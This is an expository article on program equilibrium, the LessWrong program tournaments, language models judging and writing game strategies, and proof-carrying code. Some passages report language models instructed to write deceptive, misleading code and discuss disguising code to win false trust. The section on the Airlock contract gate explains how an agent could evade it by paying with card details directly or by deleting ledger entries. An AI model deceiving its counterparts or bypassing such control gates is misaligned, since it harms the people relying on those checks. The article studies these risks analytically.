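| Both always cooperate | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Both cooperate in 11 of 18 games on average | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
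| Both always defect | 4 | DefectBot, alone (1) or with OBot (2/3 and 1/3) |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player uses it with a probability of at least 1/9. With less of it, DefectBot or OBot could exploit the other programs. In the calculation, c is the probability of CooperateBot and t is the probability of TitForTatBot. DefectBot would get 3 points against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, so 3c must be at most 2 or DefectBot would gain an advantage. OBot would get 2 points against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must also be at most 2. DupocBot's probability is lowest when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, which leaves 1/9.

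The exact minimum depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, where a defector gains more from exploiting a cooperator, the same calculation gives DupocBot a minimum of 1/4.

How much the players rely on DupocBot depends even more on which programs are in the library. A mostly cooperative population needs some programs that defect against exploiters, and DupocBot is the only one of the original eight that cooperates with its own copies and that no opponent can exploit. If CliqueBot were available, the players could cooperate without DupocBot. The same is true of CIMCIC, which Duclaux and colleagues add in a larger library and which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's.

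Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program becomes more common if it scores above the average. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15 and 100 percent, and CooperateBot also survived in 962 of them.

Full cooperation was slightly less common in two further tests. The first added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot to the library. There, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. The second used the original library but assumed that proofs of failed searches do fit the budget, and 95.9 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

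### Drift toward unconditional cooperation

CooperateBot survives because DupocBot treats it as well as any other cooperator. In a fully cooperative population the two earn the same, so their shares stay fixed in the simulation, though chance would keep changing them in a real population. If CooperateBot's share rises above 2/3, or above 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs, DefectBot scores more than every other program and can spread. The players in Rubinstein's model also lose their ability to retaliate, but they drop it to use fewer states, whereas here it can disappear by chance.

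A reader commenting on a forum post by LaVictoire argued that a population of FairBots will drift in this way until DefectBots take over. The simulations are some evidence against this. Their starting populations contained DefectBots, but nearly all ended in cooperation, so DefectBots can spread for a while without taking over. However, the simulations leave out chance events, and if these removed every DupocBot, the population might not recover.

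PrudentBot might stop the drift, since it defects against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that it could drive CooperateBots out of a population and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive, although they add that the payoffs should include a penalty for its extra proof search. The commenter objects that PrudentBots can themselves drift. They cooperate with FairBots, so a PrudentBot that loses its second test scores the same as before, and once enough of them have lost it, CooperateBots can spread again. The commenter makes an exception for CliqueBots, which defect against any altered copy.

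## How well do programs and language models read each other's code in practice?

DupocBot's proof search takes far too long for a program that has to choose a move within seconds, so such a program needs a faster way to read its opponent. Entrants in two tournaments on the internet forum LessWrong tried several, with mixed results. Researchers have since tested language models, which can read ordinary prose as well as code. The best models in these tests judged most strategies correctly, but few of the people who wrote the strategies were trying to mislead the models.

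### The tournament of 2013

In 2013, a LessWrong user called AlexMennen ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program played every other program once, receiving its opponent's source code and having ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got what it would have earned against a defector. AlexMennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

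According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. Luck matters a lot in a single run with so many random moves, so a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Moved at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
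| rpglover64 | Chose by coin toss | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose by coin toss | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, but always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

The two coin-tossing programs fell to sixth and seventh place in the reruns, and the two best programs defected against nearly everyone.

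In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) concludes from the original result that attempts to analyze code failed thoroughly. (Glass mistakenly credits the tournament to Benja Fallenstein.) These attempts did slightly better in the reruns, where three of the four most elaborate programs finished in the top five. However, selbram's program did so by defecting every time, which doesn't require reading the opponent's code. Selbram had expected many more opponents that would simulate the program and cooperate.

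The programs that cooperated with selbram's read their opponents' code very badly. A commenter found that all but two of them would always have cooperated with DefectBot as well. The program in last place searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine", the name for a program that prints its own text. It cooperated with selbram's program because it found that word, and it would have cooperated with DefectBot because it found none of its search words. This is probably the tournament that Oesterheld remembered for its keyword tests, but the winner ignored its opponents' code.

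Ordinary programming errors caused some of the problems. A program by nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and another entrant cut most of a program's logic shortly before the deadline because of bugs. Several people did not know Scheme. The entrants who put in the most work also misjudged their opponents. They prepared for other sophisticated programs, but the field included three CooperateBots and four programs that moved at random.

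One forum member started writing a program to analyze its opponent's code without running it, but never finished. The program was meant to treat the use of many language features as defection because it could not analyze them. These included some kinds of loop and some ways of generating random numbers. A cooperative opponent would have had to avoid these features even where they were harmless.

CooperateBot was the easiest cooperator to read, and at least two people submitted it partly for that reason. One of them had noticed that many strategies discussed on the forum tested whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, and expected such programs to cooperate with CooperateBot itself. But the three CooperateBots finished 16th to 18th in the reruns. As with Axelrod's unconditional cooperators, understanding them perfectly gave an opponent no reason to cooperate.

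### Running the opponent's code

Most of the serious entrants in 2013 had their program simulate the opponent by running its code to see what it returned, rather than analyze its text. Simulation works well when programs that do the same thing are written differently. A program that reads "if 1 = 1, return D; otherwise return C" looks more complicated than "return D", but both return D when run. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does.

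Simulating an opponent once doesn't reliably predict its move if it makes random choices. An opponent that tosses a coin may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game. Running the simulation ten times would usually reveal the randomness, but would use ten times as much of the time limit.

A more basic problem arises when both programs simulate each other. Consider a program that copies its opponent:

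```
MimicBot, reading the other program:
    run the other program on MimicBot's text
    return whatever it returns
```

When two MimicBots play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither returns a move. Löb's theorem lets DupocBot avoid a similar loop, but it doesn't help MimicBot, because a simulation has to run every step.

Programmers have found several ways to end the chain. The simplest is to run the opponent against a third program. JusticeBot, one of the sample programs for the 2014 tournament, checks what its opponent does against CooperateBot. This check always ends if the opponent also avoids starting an endless chain, but it only shows how the opponent treats CooperateBot. PrudentBot, for example, would fail the test because it defects against CooperateBot, although it cooperates with its own copies.

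A time limit also ends the chain, but opponents can exploit it. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that tried to simulate it twice ran out of time and got 0 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting.

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a more reliable solution, which lets the program stop simulating at random. For example, a program could cooperate immediately with a probability of 5 percent and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. When two copies meet, one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates without simulating further, after a chain of 20 programs on average. Each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. However, the program also cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time, which lowers its average score in that matchup from 1 point to 0.95.

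### The tournament of 2014

In a repeated game with a known last round, programs can avoid an endless chain of simulations by simulating only later rounds. In a 100-round game, a program in round 98 can simulate its opponent's move in round 99, which may depend on a simulation of round 100, but the chain stops there. LessWrong user tetronian2 organized a tournament of this kind in 2014 and answered questions about the rules under *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*.

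The tournament provided simulation as a built-in operation with a time limit, so entrants did not have to write their own. Glass sees this as a response to the failures of 2013. The tournament also withheld the source code, which the organizer called a deliberate choice. The organizer picked the programming language Haskell because it makes restricting what a program can do easy. The tournament was no longer strictly a program game, since a program could run its opponent but could not read it. CliqueBot, for instance, would have had no source code to compare.

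Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. After each stage, the lower-scoring half dropped out, until one program was left or all the remaining programs tied. The organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three reached the final together and cooperated throughout. The organizer describes their common strategy as simulating the opponent to find out whether it will punish a defection, and defecting only if it won't.

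Axelrod's argument for clarity depends on opponents like these, which most large tournaments lack. The results suggest that simple reciprocity did well against them. SimHatingTitForTat played tit-for-tat until its opponent deviated from it, then defected for good. It never simulated anything, but it always survived the first stage, and its average score there was second only to CheeseBot's, according to a commenter. DavidMonRoBot's author, philh, thought that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as DavidMonRoBot.

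Philh also designed DavidMonRoBot to be easy for other programs to simulate. It spent only a few hundred milliseconds on its own simulations, so that an opponent running it would be less likely to hit the time limit. Philh considered having it defect in the last round but decided against it, because other programs would have predicted this. That caution mattered less than philh expected, since one opponent defected against DavidMonRoBot anyway.

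The most complicated entry, Pip, had almost 500 dense lines of code and sorted its opponents into many types. The organizer could not fully explain how it worked. Pip never survived the first stage, and it defected against its own copy. It lost because it behaved erratically, and its opponents generally defected as soon as it did. They could not see its code, so its loss is not good evidence that complicated code discourages opponents from cooperating. With only eleven entries, the results also depend heavily on who happened to take part.

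### Language models as readers of strategies

Language models can read code without running it or constructing a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. They gave each model the code of a strategy and asked whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the correct answers by playing the matches.

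The researchers also prepared two altered versions of each strategy to test whether models relied on familiar names. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless names for the strategies. The obfuscated version also replaces all other names, such as those of variables and functions, with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
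|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, told to reason step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), told to reason step by step | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The stronger models did almost as well without the names, so they were not just recognizing "TitForTat" and recalling what it does. But they may still have recognized the logic of well-known strategies, since the library and writing about it were probably in their training data. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy much more than the names did. Mistral Small, for example, got 40.2 percent right on the original code when it answered directly, which is worse than guessing, and 79.7 percent when it reasoned first.

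Models were significantly less accurate with strategies that use random numbers, the kind that defeated simulators in 2013. Some of the difficulty may come from the question "will it always cooperate?", because the answer can depend on luck. A strategy that defects 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of cooperating ten rounds in a row.

For strategies without random choices, a program could have answered every question correctly by playing the ten rounds, as the researchers did to get their answers. The test therefore measures how well models understand code, not how well an agent could do with all the tools available to it. It is also easier than a program game in that the opponent is always the same simple cooperator, while a player in a program game needs to know what the other program will do against the player's own.

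### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. At every stage, each model wrote a Python program, and the two programs played a base game of ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code as they played. From the second stage on, each model could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

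The two base games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own color and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that color. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers measured complexity by the number of separate paths through a program and by the estimated effort needed to understand it. Both measures fell from stage to stage in the prisoner's dilemma and rose for most of the Coin Game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain that variants of tit-for-tat are nearly optimal in the prisoner's dilemma and hard to exploit, while the Coin Game requires a program to plan routes and predict where coins will appear.

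The experiment doesn't show that the models simplified their programs so that opponents could understand them, because nobody compared a simple program with a complicated one that behaved the same way. The models may have just found that the extra code was useless. Much of what they removed was code for analyzing the opponent's program. The programs read each other most in the first stage and then relied more on the history of moves, while the models read the opponent's code between stages. Only 9.9 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In a single game, the models would have had no previous program to read.

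Some models had instructions to maximize their score and to use deception where it helped, for example by writing misleading code. A second, cooperative group had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third had instructions only to maximize its score. Only the deceptive models often wrote programs mainly to mislead, yet they did not score much more than their opponents. The cooperative models lost a few points to the other two groups.

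This is encouraging, but it does not mean deception would disappear. The researchers used the average scores to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. Every player was a copy of Kimi K2, so the contests do not show what happens when a stronger model tries to deceive a weaker one.

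### Strategies in plain language

If a model is going to summarize the opponent's code anyway, players could submit the summary instead. Glass tested this with more recent models. A player called the dictator has 60 points and can either share them equally with a recipient or take them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy to decide whether to share. Each of nine strategies played the dictator against all nine, including itself, for 81 decisions.

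| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators, unless they are too generous to exploiters | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | With recipients that reciprocate cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | With recipients that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
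| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, made the original decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in 79 of the 81 cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 78. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with each other in 93.8 percent. (Claude Fable 5's safety filters wrongly blocked eight cases involving Chivalry, so an older model decided those.)

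These figures make the task look a little easier than it is. Generous and Selfish ignore the recipient, so 18 of the 81 decisions require no interpretation, and in another seven the recipient is Selfish. All five disagreements are among the other 56 decisions and concern borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to exploiters.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the decisions are right. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could check their models' answers by running the code, but some of Glass's documents have no single correct reading. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares if the other would share, so both sharing and both taking would be equally consistent. The models choose sharing, partly because they associate Mirror with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. DupocBot's code settles a similar question, but Mirror's cooperation depends on how the judge tends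 to read such documents, and a different judge could read them differently.

Glass also calculates how much each player loses from a misreading. A player values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each additional point is worth less than the one before. All 60 points are worth ln 61, or 4.11, and half of them are worth ln 31, or 3.43. A dictator that mistakes an exploiter for a cooperator and shares with it therefore loses 0.68. A recipient loses 3.43, about five times as much, if the dictator mistakes it for an exploiter. The misunderstood player bears most of the loss, as does a cooperator that DupocBot can't read, so players in this game have more reason to make their own documents clear than to read other players' documents carefully.

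The factor of five comes from Glass's logarithmic formula for the value of points. If every point were worth the same, the dictator would lose 30 points by sharing and the recipient would gain 30, so the two mistakes would be equally bad. With the logarithmic formula and fewer than about 26 points to divide, the factor would be below four.

Players may refuse to cooperate even when they understand each other perfectly. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both designed to reward cooperation and punish exploitation, yet they take from each other even though each reads the other correctly. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous also rewards exploiters, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator.

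Glass is the only author, the pool has just nine strategies, and the documents, which state their rules openly, total about 500 words. A document can't misrepresent what its player will do in this game, because the judge applies the document itself. A summary of an agent's code, however, could be wrong or dishonest, and Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would make a difference.

### Proofs that language models find

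A language model can also look for a proof and have a separate program check it. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a system that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and tries to produce a Lean theorem about what two programs do when they play each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, by Duclaux and four of the five colleagues who worked on the larger study of DupocBot and its relatives.

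The researchers began with nine programs, which make 45 pairings if each program also meets its own copy. They wrote proofs of all 45 outcomes by hand and checked them in Lean. Their system then proved 40 of them again without human help. This is promising for a task that requires reasoning about proofs of limited length, but people had already proved every theorem, so we can't infer how often the system would succeed with an unfamiliar program.

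Lean guarantees only that a proof is valid for the program as written in Lean. The system translates a description in ordinary language into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, it may prove a true theorem about the wrong program. Such mistakes are quite possible, since even experts misread DIMCID's one-sentence rule. A player that starts from the opponent's actual code avoids part of this risk.

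### Judgment and proof

The proof system succeeded in 89 percent of its cases, and o4-mini answered correctly in 88 percent of the original cases in SPARC, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test. The tasks are too different to compare these rates directly. The failures also differ in kind. Wrong answers from o4-mini looked just like right ones, but when the proof system failed, it produced no proof. A program like DupocBot would then defect, so it would miss some chances to cooperate, but no opponent could exploit it.

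A player that sometimes misreads its opponent's code can still give that opponent good reason to cooperate. Suppose the player cooperates exactly when it predicts that its opponent will, and its predictions are wrong 12 percent of the time whatever the opponent does. With Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates gets 3 points in 88 percent of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2.64. One that defects gets 5 points in 12 percent of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.48. Cooperating is the better choice as long as the error rate is below two-sevenths, or about 29 percent.

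This assumes that a defector can't make mistakes more likely. If it can disguise its code so that the player wrongly trusts it more than 41 percent of the time, defecting gives it a higher payoff than cooperating openly. This could happen even to a player with excellent judgment of ordinary programs. SPARC does not measure this danger, because the library's strategies were not written to fool anyone and renaming variables is a mild disguise. The deceptive models in the repeated games did try to mislead, with little success, but they were all copies of one 2025 model.

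Proof works best against defectors that disguise their code, because no disguise lets them exploit DupocBot. But Glass argues that judgment is better at recognizing the same strategy in different words, and calls cooperation based on proof brittle because a harmless rewrite defeats it. That is true of CliqueBot, which compares texts, but DupocBot still cooperates with a rewritten program as long as a short enough proof of cooperation exists. Rewriting can make that proof longer, though, even when a person or a language model may see at once that nothing important has changed.

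Whoever writes a program usually knows why it cooperates, so it may be wasteful to make every opponent work this out independently. A commenter on the 2013 results suggested letting entrants submit machine-checkable proofs about their own programs, which the tournament would verify before play. Opponents could then rely on the proven claims without being good at analyzing code.

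## Can a complicated agent certify its cooperation cheaply?

Computer scientists developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for operating systems, which often have to run code from untrusted authors. The author supplies a proof that the code has a stated property, and the recipient only has to check the proof. A player in a program game faces a similar problem with a rival's program. If the same method works for cooperation, most of an agent can be as complicated as its author likes, as long as the part that decides whether it cooperates has a short proof.

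### A proof supplied with the code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the idea on packet filters. A packet filter is a small program that selects which packets of data arriving from a network to pass to an application. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the kernel's memory. A common solution was to interpret the filter one instruction at a time and check each memory access, which made the filter about ten times slower.

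Proof-carrying code replaces these repeated checks with a single one:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and may write only to the scratch memory. It may only jump forward in its code, so it always finishes, and it must leave certain registers alone.
2. The filter's author derives from the code a logical statement that no run of it can break the policy, and proves this statement.
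3. The author sends the code and the proof.
4. The kernel derives the statement again from the code it has received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the filter at full speed with no further checks.

Because the kernel derives the statement itself, the author can't substitute one that is easier to prove. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The recipient has to trust only the checker, which is about five pages of C code, and the policy, which includes the rules for deriving the statement.

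Necula and Lee measured four filters on a workstation with a 175 MHz processor:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

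Finding a proof took five to ten seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the search program sometimes needed a person's help. After about 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the researchers' network, the last filter had saved as much time over the interpreter as checking its proof had taken.

These programs were very small and had no loops. The proofs show only that they obey the safety policy, so even a filter that rejected every packet could be certified. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, also certified a program with a loop, but this requires the programmer to supply a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula doubted that this method of finding proofs would scale to realistic programs, and expected more from compilers that produce a proof while they translate the code.

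Necula also pointed out that programmers can make a program easier to prove safe by adding checks to it. For example, it may be hard to prove that a program never reads past the end of a list, but it becomes easy if the program tests the position before each read.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A recipient can't avoid the need for such proofs by building a perfect test. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavior and others lack it, no program can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't.

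To see why this holds for cooperation, take any program M and any input w, and write a new program:

```
run M on w
return C
```

This program ignores its opponent and returns C if and only if M finishes. A perfect test for cooperation could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on any given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves the general case using the same construction, with other behaviors in place of "return C".

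One might hope to avoid the problem by admitting only programs that always halt, as Duclaux and colleagues do. A reader could then run such a program to see how it treats a particular opponent. But this doesn't settle how it treats all opponents, as another program shows:

```
run M on w for as many steps as the other program's text has characters
if M has finished:
    return D
otherwise:
    return C
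```

This program always halts, but it cooperates with every opponent only if M never finishes. No test can decide for every M and w whether M finishes.

Rice's theorem rules out a general test that can tell whether any given program cooperates, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program does, and an author can choose to write one whose proof is easy. A program that comes without a proof may still cooperate, but the recipient hasn't been shown that it will.

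Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a similar distinction for AI models. No general test can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given requirement, but designers can build models that provably meet it by combining operations from a finite set already proven to meet it. Melo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee should come from a system's architecture, not from later attempts to correct an arbitrary model.

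Relying on proofs excludes some programs that cooperate with every opponent. Suppose that every program that always halts and cooperates with all opponents had a proof of this. Then, given any program that always halts, we could search for such a proof while also running the program against one opponent after another to look for a defection. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, which would give us a general test for whether an always-halting program cooperates with everyone, and no such test can exist. Therefore, whatever true axioms the players agree on, some unconditional cooperators have no proof, and an author who wants a certificate has to write a different program.

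### Exchanging certificates in a program game

Critch and colleagues write DupocBot as a proof checker and a loop that feeds the checker every text up to the proof budget. The obvious change is to remove the loop and check only a text that the opponent submits. The program would then cooperate if that text proves that the opponent will cooperate with it.

This works against CooperateBot, but it becomes circular when two programs of this kind play each other. Whether program 2 cooperates depends on the certificate it receives about program 1, so a proof that program 2 will cooperate has to refer to that certificate. That certificate in turn has to refer to the one about program 2. The two certificates can't both quote each other in full, because each would have to be longer than the other.

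Programs that search for proofs can escape this circle through Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues show that this works even for CIMCIC, whose rule is roughly "I will if you will". Two CIMCICs with large enough proof-search budgets cooperate, even though their code doesn't specify which should commit first.

Critch and colleagues also note that DupocBot's move doesn't depend on the order in which it tries the texts. If the first text is a proof that two DupocBots cooperate, both can finish in a tiny fraction of a second. A submitted proof could serve as this first text. But if that proof were wrong, DupocBot would still have to try all the other texts, so it would take impossibly long to return D against a defector. A version that stopped after the first text would be a different program, so the proof about DupocBot would not apply to it.

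A certificate can avoid the circle by describing a general rule instead of the opponent's next move. Suppose the players agree on the following rule:

> Cooperate with any program that comes with a valid proof that it follows this rule.

The rule refers to itself, but logicians can write it as a precise statement using the same method that produces the sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. A program that follows it is very short:

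```
read the other program and its certificate
if the certificate proves that the other program follows the rule:
    return C
otherwise:
    return D
```

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. Each author proves that their own program follows the rule. For the program above, the proof is easy. If a valid certificate arrives, the condition in the second line holds, so the program returns C. The proof needs no facts about the opponent and doesn't use Löb's theorem.
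2. The players submit their programs and certificates, and the organizer passes each program and its certificate to the other program.
3. Program 1 forms the statement "program 2 follows the rule" from program 2's text, and checks that the certificate proves it. Program 2 does the same for program 1.
4. Both checks succeed, so both programs return C.

A program can't obtain a valid certificate and then defect against program 1. The certificate proves that the program cooperates with every program that supplies a valid certificate, and program 1 has supplied one. This depends on the organizer delivering both certificates. If program 1's certificate got lost, program 2 could defect without breaking the rule and get 5 points while program 1 cooperated.

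Each author needs only one certificate, whoever the opponents are. Proofs about particular pairings would have to cover 4,950 pairs for 100 programs, not counting programs paired with their own copies. Unlike with CliqueBot, players can use different code, but they must agree on the rule, the axioms and the exact meaning of each instruction in the programming language.

CooperateBot also follows this rule, so a population could drift toward unconditional cooperation, just as it could with DupocBot. The players could prevent this by adding "and defect against all other programs" to the rule. The short program above also follows this stricter rule, which is just as easy to prove because checking a single text always ends. PrudentBot, which also excludes CooperateBot, has to prove that a whole search fails. However, all programs that follow the stricter rule treat any given opponent and certificate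 the same way, so their authors cannot make exceptions.

A certificate should also include a time limit. The short program that searches for three cubes adding up to 42 provably returns C, but it would first have to try numbers up to about 80 quadrillion, and no opponent could wait that long. The rule could avoid this by requiring a program to return its move within, say, a million steps of finishing its check.

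Critch and colleagues imagine a version for companies, which they call a cooperative affidavit. Two companies inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement isn't a contract and adds no penalties. It works only if each company already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will.

### A small verified program around a large unverified one

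The short program only chooses between C and D, but a useful agent has to make many other decisions. Suppose that an agent has to divide ten hours of computing time between itself and another agent. Its owner wants to guarantee at least half to any agent with a valid certificate, but the agent makes its plans with a neural network that nobody can analyze. A short outer program can provide the guarantee:

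```
ask the inner program for a division, and wait at most one minute
if no division arrives:
    choose 5 hours each
if the other agent has a valid certificate and would get less than 5 hours:
    choose 5 hours each
carry out the chosen division
```

The last "if" ensures that a certified agent gets at least five hours, whatever the inner program proposes. The proof is the same whether the inner program has ten lines or billions of weights. This is Necula's trick of adding a check, applied to the agent as a whole. The outer program controls when the agent cooperates, and the inner program controls everything else, such as how to use the agent's own hours and whether to offer more than half.

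In many agreements, the outer program can't simply replace a bad choice with a good one, because whether an action is acceptable depends on circumstances. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a gate, called the Airlock, that all of an AI agent's requests must pass through. With each request, such as a payment or a booking, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps the terms of a contract. The gate uses the contract, a model of what each action can do, and the information the agent can see to work out what the agent must prove. The agent may find the proof by any method, and the gate only checks it.

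In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. A separate deposit of 300 euros pays the agency when the work is done. A session could go like this:

| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
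| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Get a rating for the Belvedere, then ask again | 5 both times, so the agent still can't book it |
| Book the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for up to 900 euros | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email | Rejected, because the address isn't the consulate's |
| Collect the 300 euros before the visa arrives | Rejected |
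| Collect the 300 euros with all nights booked and the visa granted | Accepted, without further approval from the family |

The gate rejects these requests because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so it doesn't have to detect the commission or the fraud. Under the assumptions of the design, the guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, and Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized the argument in Lean. But the guarantee covers only what the contract specifies, so among hotels rated 7 or higher, the agent can still choose the one that pays the agency the most.

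The deposit makes each side's cooperation depend on the other's. The agency can collect it only by doing the work, after which the family can't withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back. The payment depends on what the agency has done, whereas in a program equilibrium each program responds to the other's code.

A gate that blocks bad bookings can't make an agent find a good one. The gate sometimes also has to act on its own to keep the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill so far is 900, the jobs cost 30 euros an hour, and shutting them down can take up to two hours. The gate can wait another hour, because an hour of work and a slow shutdown would bring the bill to at most 990 euros. After that hour, the bill is 930 and waiting again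 could bring it to 1,020, so the gate has to stop the jobs even if the agent would keep them running.

### When the inner program can get around the outer one

The guarantee depends on the inner program having no other way to act. Ciliberto and colleagues work this out for payments. The gate keeps a ledger and enters the maximum amount of each payment before it asks the payment provider for an authorization with that limit. For each payment, this ensures that:

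amount charged ≤ limit of the authorization ≤ amount in the ledger

The total charged therefore can't exceed the ledger's total, which the gate keeps within the 2,000-euro budget. This guarantee also requires the provider to enforce its own limits, including fees.

If the agent also has the card details, it can bypass the gate and pay a merchant 2,500 euros directly. Every proof the gate has accepted is still valid, but the ledger no longer limits the charges. The limit also fails if the agent can alter the ledger. After two bookings of 900 euros, the total is 1,800, so the gate should reject a third. If the agent deletes one entry, the gate calculates a total of only 900 and accepts the third booking, and the family pays 2,700.

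A designer could include such access in the model of what may happen. But then the agent could not prove that any action keeps the contract, because the agent might itself break the contract in the meantime. The gate would reject every request, which is safe but useless.

The inner program might also change what the outer program's terms mean. A guarantee of five hours of computing time means little if the inner program can define an hour or choose the machine. The travel contract limits this risk by fixing, at signing, the model and prompt used to rate the hotels. It also keeps each rating on record, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. A hotel could still write its description to get a high rating from that model.

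Even an honest agent's proof may no longer apply if circumstances change while the gate is checking it. The proof therefore has to cover any changes that could occur within a stated number of the gate's steps. If the check takes longer, the agent has to submit a new request.

### Other ways to assure an opponent

A proof about a program is only one way to make a commitment believable, and the alternatives establish quite different things:

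| Method | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Who issued the code | What the code does |
| Proof about a program | The code has the stated property | Whether this code is the one running |
| Smart contract | Transfers on a blockchain follow published code | What happens outside the blockchain |
| Hardware attestation | A machine is running a particular version of the code | What that code does, and what other machines do |
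| Zero-knowledge proof about a model | A fixed, hidden model produced this output from this input | What the model does with other inputs, and whether anyone acts on the output |

Necula considered signatures weak because even trusted authors make mistakes or act maliciously.

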